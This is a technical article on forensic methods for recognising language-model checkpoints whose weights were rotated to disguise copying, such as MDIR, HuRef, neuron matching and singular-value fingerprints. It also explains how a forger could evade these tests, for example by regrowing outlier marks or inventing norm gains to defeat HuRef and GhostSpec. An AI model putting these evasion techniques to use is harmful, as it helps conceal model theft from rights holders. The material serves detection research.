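Several studies show that existing marks survive ordinary fine-tuning. An and colleagues found that outliers had almost the same places and sizes as in the base models in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), GPT-2's three main outlier coordinates stayed the same through fine-tuning. *Quaff* (2025) selected 5% of Phi3-3.8B's channels before fine-tuning, and these included over 90% of the outlier channels that appeared during fine-tuning.

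Training designed to shrink outliers can still leave many of them. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) fine-tuned OPT-1.3B for 4,000 steps with gated attention and a penalty on large activations. Average kurtosis was 665 afterwards, compared with 2,086 after ordinary fine-tuning.

It is less clear what happens when the optimizer changes partway through training. The researchers who trained the 12-million-parameter story model used Adam and SGD only in separate runs. They guess that a preferred basis made by Adam would survive a switch to SGD, because nothing in SGD pushes features off the axes. This guess fits the symmetry argument. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes switching from Adam to SGD, but it too compares separately trained models.

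One measurement suggests that a basis can keep much of its orientation through a long training run. McCann compared a Pythia-70m model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found that the best-fitting rotation between the two checkpoints was a distance of 16.81 from the identity, compared with 32 for a random rotation. This corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72, where 1 would mean no change and a random rotation would give about 0. If a rotated model behaves similarly, further training would add new marks without realigning the old ones with the axes.

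### A small new spike beside a large hidden one

A forger doesn't need to regrow the marks to their full size. The simpler first token from the earlier worked example has a spike of 1,000 and noise of standard deviation 1. After a random rotation, its coordinates have a standard deviation of 15.7. If further training then adds 200 to one coordinate, κ₀ rises from 3 to about 9, and the randomization test no longer flags the checkpoint as rotated.

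The examiner can remove the visible outliers and measure the remaining length of the first token's vector. In the unrotated model, removing the spike reduces the length from 1,002 to 64. In the retrained copy, removing the new spike reduces it only from about 1,022 to 1,002. Most of the vector still lies in a dominant direction spread over all the coordinates, which suggests that someone rotated the model before the latest training.

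Partly trained models that nobody has tampered with could look somewhat similar, since Pythia-410m's top coordinates held much less of the first token's squared length early in training than at the end. A model trained with OrthoAdam could also look somewhat similar.

Retraining can also damage the model. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, full fine-tuning of a Muon-trained model with Adam gave about 3% higher perplexity than fine-tuning it with Muon, and stronger updates did more harm. LoRA reduced the damage by limiting how much the weights could change, but a forger has to change them to create new outliers.

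### Which forgeries a single checkpoint can expose

| Forgery | How to look for it | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing the largest outliers | Test the remaining coordinates | Sparing every coordinate with measurable structure |
| Creating a spike in a model that had none | Compare token lengths | Little, since no rotation can lengthen a token |
| Moving a hidden spike onto an axis | Test ordinary tokens, weights, embeddings and gains together | Realigning the other outlier directions as well |
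| Growing small marks with Adam | Measure the length left after removing them | Combining the training with a realigned spike |
| Retraining at length with Adam | Apply all of these checks | Possibly everything, at a cost close to that of pretraining |

Some forgeries can't be detected by any test of a single checkpoint. Suppose an honest model's preferred basis consists of twelve coordinates, and the other 4,084 have the same statistics as they would after a random rotation among themselves. Rotating those 4,084 among themselves then produces a checkpoint as typical of honest training as the original, so a test that finds nothing wrong with one will usually find nothing wrong with the other. A forger who finds the original axes and rotates the model back to them, perhaps in a different order, also leaves nothing unusual in the basis.

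Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence when the supplier has a motive to hide a rotation and the skill to forge marks. Rotation invariants can't reveal a well-made forgery in a single file, because no rotation changes them. For the same reason, they can still be compared with those of a suspected source model.

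## Can a rotated copy be recognised, or its original basis recovered?

An examiner who has the suspected source model can usually recognize a rotated copy and undo the rotation, even after fine-tuning. Without the source model, the examiner can search for directions that behave like the original axes, but finding some does not prove that the model was rotated.

### Fitting a rotation to two embedding tables

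The embedding table is the best place to start, because it comes before any normalization layer, so changes to the norm gains don't affect it. If the reference model's table is A, a rotated copy has the table AQ. The examiner takes the suspect's table B, with the tokens in the same order, and looks for the orthogonal matrix R that brings AR as close as possible to B. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The squared error is

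‖B − AR‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 · trace(RᵀAᵀB)

Only the last term depends on R. If AᵀB has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best choice is R = UVᵀ. This is the rotation in the polar decomposition of AᵀB, which splits the matrix into a rotation and a symmetric stretch.

For an exact copy, the fit returns Q, because AᵀB = (AᵀA)Q is a symmetric stretch followed by a rotation. For example, the Q used earlier turns two tokens' embeddings, (7, 1) and (1, 3), into (5.657, 4.243) and (2.828, −1.414). AᵀB is then [[42.4, 28.3], [14.1, 0]], and its rotation part is Q. Real embedding tables have far more tokens than coordinates (128,256 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), which is enough to determine R. If the two models have different tokenizers, the examiner can use the tokens they share.

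Comparing embedding lengths is one way to recognise a rotated copy without any fitting. A rotation preserves the length of every embedding, so the 128,256 lengths in a rotated copy of Llama 3.1 8B match the original's up to rounding and perhaps one overall scale factor. Two independently trained models would not match that closely. Fine-tuning would make the match less exact.

### MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, build a test called MDIR on this fit. They find the permutation matrix P closest to R, meaning the one that maximizes t = trace(PRᵀ). If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and nobody has mixed the coordinates, R is close to a permutation and t is a large fraction of d.

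If the models started from separate random weights, R should be a uniformly random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one of the tables is Gaussian, as it usually is before training. For any one permutation, a random rotation reaches a trace of t with probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). There are d! permutations to choose from, so they use the bound

p ≤ d! · exp(−t²/2)

With d = 4,096, the bound falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 245. The largest possible t is 4,096.

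The team trained four models of 291 million parameters from two random seeds and two datasets. Only the pairs with the same seed gave significant results, so training on the same data doesn't by itself produce a match.

Damaging or replacing the embeddings does little to hide a copy. In one experiment, adding noise as large as the embeddings to Llama 3.2 3B left t at 3,048 out of 3,072, although the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 54% to 26%, about the level of guessing. In another, the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B were discarded and the model was retrained with a different tokenizer, starting the new embedding table from zeros. At this model's width of 896, t has to exceed about 102 to indicate a copy. It was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, 179.6 after 3.3 billion and 325.9 after 12 billion, by which time all 896 coordinates matched. The new embeddings had to work with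 the old layers, so they ended up in the old coordinate system.

MDIR also classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting copied models. An older method, HuRef, classified 99.2% of the pairs correctly. HuRef can fail completely on rotated copies, as described below, so the benchmark can't contain many of them.

### A random rotation looks like an independent model

MDIR's embedding p-value measures how close the fitted rotation R is to a permutation. If a copier applies a random rotation, R becomes uniformly random, as it would be for an independent model. The p-value therefore cannot distinguish the copy from an independent model, even if R fits perfectly.

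The table gives the largest trace for d = 4,096. It follows from the algebra and assumes an otherwise exact copy.

| Change to the coordinates | Largest trace | Significant embedding p-value? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or reordering only | 4,096 | Yes |
| Reordering and random sign flips | about 2,048 | Yes |
| Hadamard rotation | at most 64 | No |
| Random rotation | normally below 245 | No |
| Independent model, for comparison | normally below 245 | No |

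A Hadamard rotation is still easy to recognise, because every entry of R is close to +1/64 or −1/64, and an independent model would not produce such a matrix.

For a random rotation, Zhang and Goldstein advise continuing to the attention layers. The examiner should first multiply the norm gains into the reading matrices of both models, then use R to rotate the suspect's key matrix back and compare the coordinates inside the attention heads, which a rotation of the residual stream does not change. If the copier changed nothing else, those coordinates still correspond one to one and the second p-value should be very small. Queries and keys are safer to compare than values, because a copier can freely rotate the values within a head, while rotary position embeddings restrict changes to queries and keys. Zhang and Goldstein did not try this second stage on a randomly rotated model.

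### Why unrelated models also seem to align

Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a rotation by using least squares to fit one model's weight matrix to the corresponding matrix in another. The error of the fit should distinguish a copy from an independent model, but they found that it did not do so reliably. The method also found rotations that aligned independent models, whether it was applied to weights or activations. They do not report how close these fits were.

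The shape of the matrix explains much of this. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters. A square attention matrix has only twice as many entries, so the rotation can fit a lot of noise. The table shows the cosine similarity, calculated from random matrix theory, that the best rotation achieves between two unrelated Gaussian matrices.

| Data | Rows | Coordinates | Cosine after the best rotation |
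|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on 400 tokens | 400 | 4,096 | 0.98 |
| A square attention matrix | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B's embedding table | 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B's embedding table | 128,256 | 4,096 | 0.15 |

An exact copy gives 1 in every row. The gap between a copy and chance is therefore wide for the embedding table and almost zero for a few hundred activations.

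Unrelated models should align somewhat better than Gaussian noise, since both have learned that certain words have similar meanings. McCann found such partial agreement between Pythia models. This doesn't affect MDIR's p-value, which depends only on the fitted rotation R and not on the quality of the fit. Shared training data can improve the fit between two independent models, but it should not make R resemble a permutation. If a copy has been randomly rotated, however, its R does not resemble a permutation either, so the examiner has to rely on the quality of the fit.

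The examiner can fit R on half of the tokens and measure the cosine on the other half, where unrelated Gaussian tables would score about 0. They can then apply the same R to the other matrices. The same rotation applies throughout the model, so a copy should match everywhere up to rounding if nobody has trained it further or altered it inside its layers.

This approach can also give an exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues compare the suspect with copies of the reference whose neurons have been reordered. Their test works with any statistic and needs no assumption about how the suspect was trained. Computing the statistic can therefore include fitting R to the embedding tables, rotating the suspect's up matrices back, and measuring how well each neuron matches the reference neuron with the same index. Reordering the reference's neurons doesn't change its embeddings, so R only has to be fitted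 once. This combination follows from their theorem, but they did not test it, and it would lose its power if the copier had also shuffled the neurons.

Alignment also threatens rotation as a privacy measure. In the scheme of Yukhimchuk and colleagues, a server that already had the unrotated weights could in principle fit R to the attention output and down-projection matrices, which have 589,824 rows in total in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping the rotation secret therefore depends partly on whether the server can get the original weights.

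### HuRef's invariants and changed gains

Some methods try to avoid fitting altogether by comparing quantities that a rotation cannot change. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, multiplies weight matrices together so that the rotation cancels. With E as the embedding table, one of its three products is

E · W_query · W_keyᵀ · Eᵀ

Rotating the model turns E into EQ and W_query into QᵀW_query, but their product is unchanged because QQᵀ is the identity. The other products use the value and output matrices and, as Zhu and colleagues interpret the method, the gate and down matrices.

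These products leave out the norm gains. Zhu and colleagues exploited this by rotating Llama 2 7B and two fine-tuned versions of it and giving each layer invented gains. The invented gains are then between Q and Qᵀ, so the two no longer cancel. The table shows each model's similarity to the original Llama 2 7B and the result of Zhu and colleagues' own test, which is based on MLP neurons.

| Model | Query–key | Value–output | Gate–down | Neuron matching |
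|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned from Llama 2* | | | | |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Nous-Hermes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| *Independent* | | | | |
| Llama 1 7B | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| AmberChat | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| *Rotated, with invented gains* | | | | |
| Llama 2 itself | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
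| Vicuna 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Nous-Hermes | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

After rotation, all three HuRef similarities drop to about the level of independent models, even for an exact copy of Llama 2. The rotated copies score slightly above the independent models in the value–output and gate–down columns, but three models of each kind are too few to set a threshold between 0.04 and 0.07.

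The examiner can repair the query–key and value–output products by multiplying the stored gains into the reading matrices of both models before computing the products. The invented gains then cancel, and an exact copy again gives the same products as the original. The gate–down product needs more care, because a copier can also rescale individual neurons in the down matrix. Zhu and colleagues did not test a corrected version of HuRef.

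### Matching neurons

The neuron test identified every rotated copy because rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the MLP's neurons, which a copier can reorder and rescale but not mix.

The test runs the same text through the reference and suspect models. It records each neuron's gate matrix outputs over all tokens, then finds the one-to-one matching between the two models' neurons that gives the highest total cosine similarity. It repeats this with the outputs of the up matrix. A copier who moves a neuron has to move its gate and up weights together, so if the first four reference neurons match suspect neurons 3, 1, 4 and 2 on gate outputs, they should match the same neurons on up outputs. In independent models, the two matchings should agree only by chance.

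The score comes from the rank correlation between the two matchings. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so the correlation between two random matchings has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Even a correlation of 0.1 would be strong evidence, and the test combines the results of all 32 layers.

There is no proof that the score is an exact p-value, but it behaved like one across 141 pairs of independent models, with values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the scores were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03, so similar training alone did not produce anything like the scores for copies.

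A copier would have trouble evading detection by retraining the MLPs. The team replaced Vicuna's 32 MLP layers one at a time with a randomly initialized MLP twice as wide, trained to reproduce the old layer's outputs on Gaussian noise. Every replacement still matched Llama 2. The weakest match, with a score of about 10⁻²⁶, was in layer 31, where the replacement was also by far the least accurate. In Llama 2 7B this layer cancels the massive activations, so its huge outputs may have been hard to learn.

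The test as described seems to have a weakness. Flipping the signs of a whole up matrix and the corresponding down matrix leaves the MLP's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But it gives each neuron's up output a cosine of −1 with its true partner, so the matching avoids the correct pairs. Using the absolute value of the cosine for the up outputs would fix this.

A match also doesn't establish the direction of copying. The suspect could come from the reference, the reference from the suspect, or both from a common ancestor.

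### Singular values as fingerprints

Rotating a matrix does not change its singular values, so they can serve as a fingerprint. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that uses the singular values of two products in each layer, W_query · W_keyᵀ and W_value · W_output. On 55 pairs of models, its better variant reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed copies and false alarms) of 0.987, with a threshold chosen to maximise the score on those same pairs.

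Wang and colleagues prove that changes inside the attention layer leave the products unchanged. A pure rotation of the residual stream also preserves the singular values, but changing the gains does not. Suppose W_query · W_keyᵀ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the gains are 2 and 0.5, as in the earlier example.

| Weights | Singular values |
|---|---|
| Original, as stored | 1 and 1 |
| Gains folded, with or without a rotation | 4 and 0.25 |
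| Rotated, with invented gains of 0.5 and 2 | 8.92 and 0.11 |
| Any of these, after multiplying in the stored gains | 4 and 0.25 |

GhostSpec computes its fingerprints from the stored matrices without the gains, so a rotated copy can have a different fingerprint from its source. Multiplying the gains into the matrices of both models first makes the fingerprints equal.

To test evasion, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to push its singular values away from the original's, and found it hard to do so without hurting the model's performance. But invented gains change the singular values of the stored matrices without any training or loss of quality. How much they change in a real model depends on how much the gains vary.

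One experiment suggests that folding and rotation alone may not change such a fingerprint very much. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses the singular values of the query–key product in the first eight layers and the eigenvalues of W_queryᵀ · W_key. On its distance scale, models derived from Llama 2 7B or Qwen2.5-7B were at most about 23 from their source, and unrelated models were at least 34 away. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 24. When they pruned Llama 2 7B with *SliceGPT*, the distance stayed below 24 even after the pruning had badly damaged the model. *SliceGPT* folds the gains and rotates the residual stream before deleting anything, so this was in effect a test on a rotated model, though not one with invented gains. They presented it as a test of pruning, and their deliberate attack on the residual stream only reordered its coordinates.

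### Searching for the axes without a reference

Without a reference model, the examiner can try to find the original axes from their statistics. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard method for separating mixed signals, such as voices recorded by several microphones. It looks for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible.

One common measure of this is kurtosis, calculated here for a single direction over many tokens rather than for a single token over its coordinates. Suppose the original coordinates s₁, s₂, … are independent and have the same variance, and a direction mixes them with weights aᵢ whose squares add up to 1. Its excess kurtosis is

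Σᵢ aᵢ⁴ · kᵢ

where kᵢ is the excess kurtosis of coordinate i. If two coordinates each have an excess kurtosis of 6, a direction halfway between them has only 3. The peaks are at the original axes, so a search that climbs to them can undo the rotation. The order and signs of the axes remain unknown, since reordering or flipping them doesn't affect kurtosis.

In the residual stream, the spikes of a massive activation appear together in nearly fixed proportions, which violates ICA's assumption that the sources are independent. For the two first-token spikes in Llama 3.1 8B, ICA would tend to find one direction between the two axes, because the data contain almost nothing to separate them.

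ICA also can't recover Gaussian coordinates, since every rotation of independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance has the same distribution. If 60 of 4,096 coordinates are non-Gaussian, ICA can't determine how the other 4,036 are oriented among themselves, which leaves 97% of the rotation's free parameters unknown. The examiner might recover a few outlier axes, but not the original checkpoint.

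### Non-Gaussian directions need not be old axes

Some directions with high kurtosis are accidents of the sample. For example, suppose the vectors of 100,000 tokens are pure Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions. Along the direction that points at one of these tokens, that token has a value of about 64, while the others have magnitudes of around 1, so the kurtosis is about 158. The excess is roughly d²/n for n tokens, so it takes about 17 million tokens to bring it down to 1. Such a direction can be detected by measuring it on fresh text, where its kurtosis falls back to 3.

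ICA can also find meaningful directions that were never coordinate axes. Language models represent many concepts as directions in the residual stream, and if a concept is absent from most text, activations along its direction have a heavy-tailed distribution. Training with a rotation-equivariant optimizer would still produce such directions, but would not favour aligning them with the coordinate axes. ICA could then rotate them onto the axes, producing a convincing "original" basis that the model never had. A model can also represent more concepts than it has coordinates, in which case their directions can't all be at right angles and no rotation could put each one on its own axis.

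An examiner can measure how serious this problem is by running ICA on ordinary Adam-trained models known to be unrotated. The models don't need to be rotated first, because ICA doesn't favor any coordinate system. If most of the directions ICA finds lie on the coordinate axes, its results on a suspect checkpoint deserve some trust. If most lie elsewhere, ICA is finding concepts rather than axes.

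Stronger confirmation requires evidence that the search did not use. If the original file was in bfloat16, the rounding test for a guessed rotation also works on a single direction. The examiner multiplies the writing matrices by that direction and checks whether the larger results cluster on the bfloat16 grid. The direction must be accurate to a few thousandths of a radian, and the original coordinate must have some large weights, so the test should work best for outlier coordinates.

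Another check is possible if the model originally used one matrix as both embedding table and head. In the rotated file, the matrix S relates the two. If the eigenvectors of S agree with the directions that ICA found, those directions were very probably axes of the original model.
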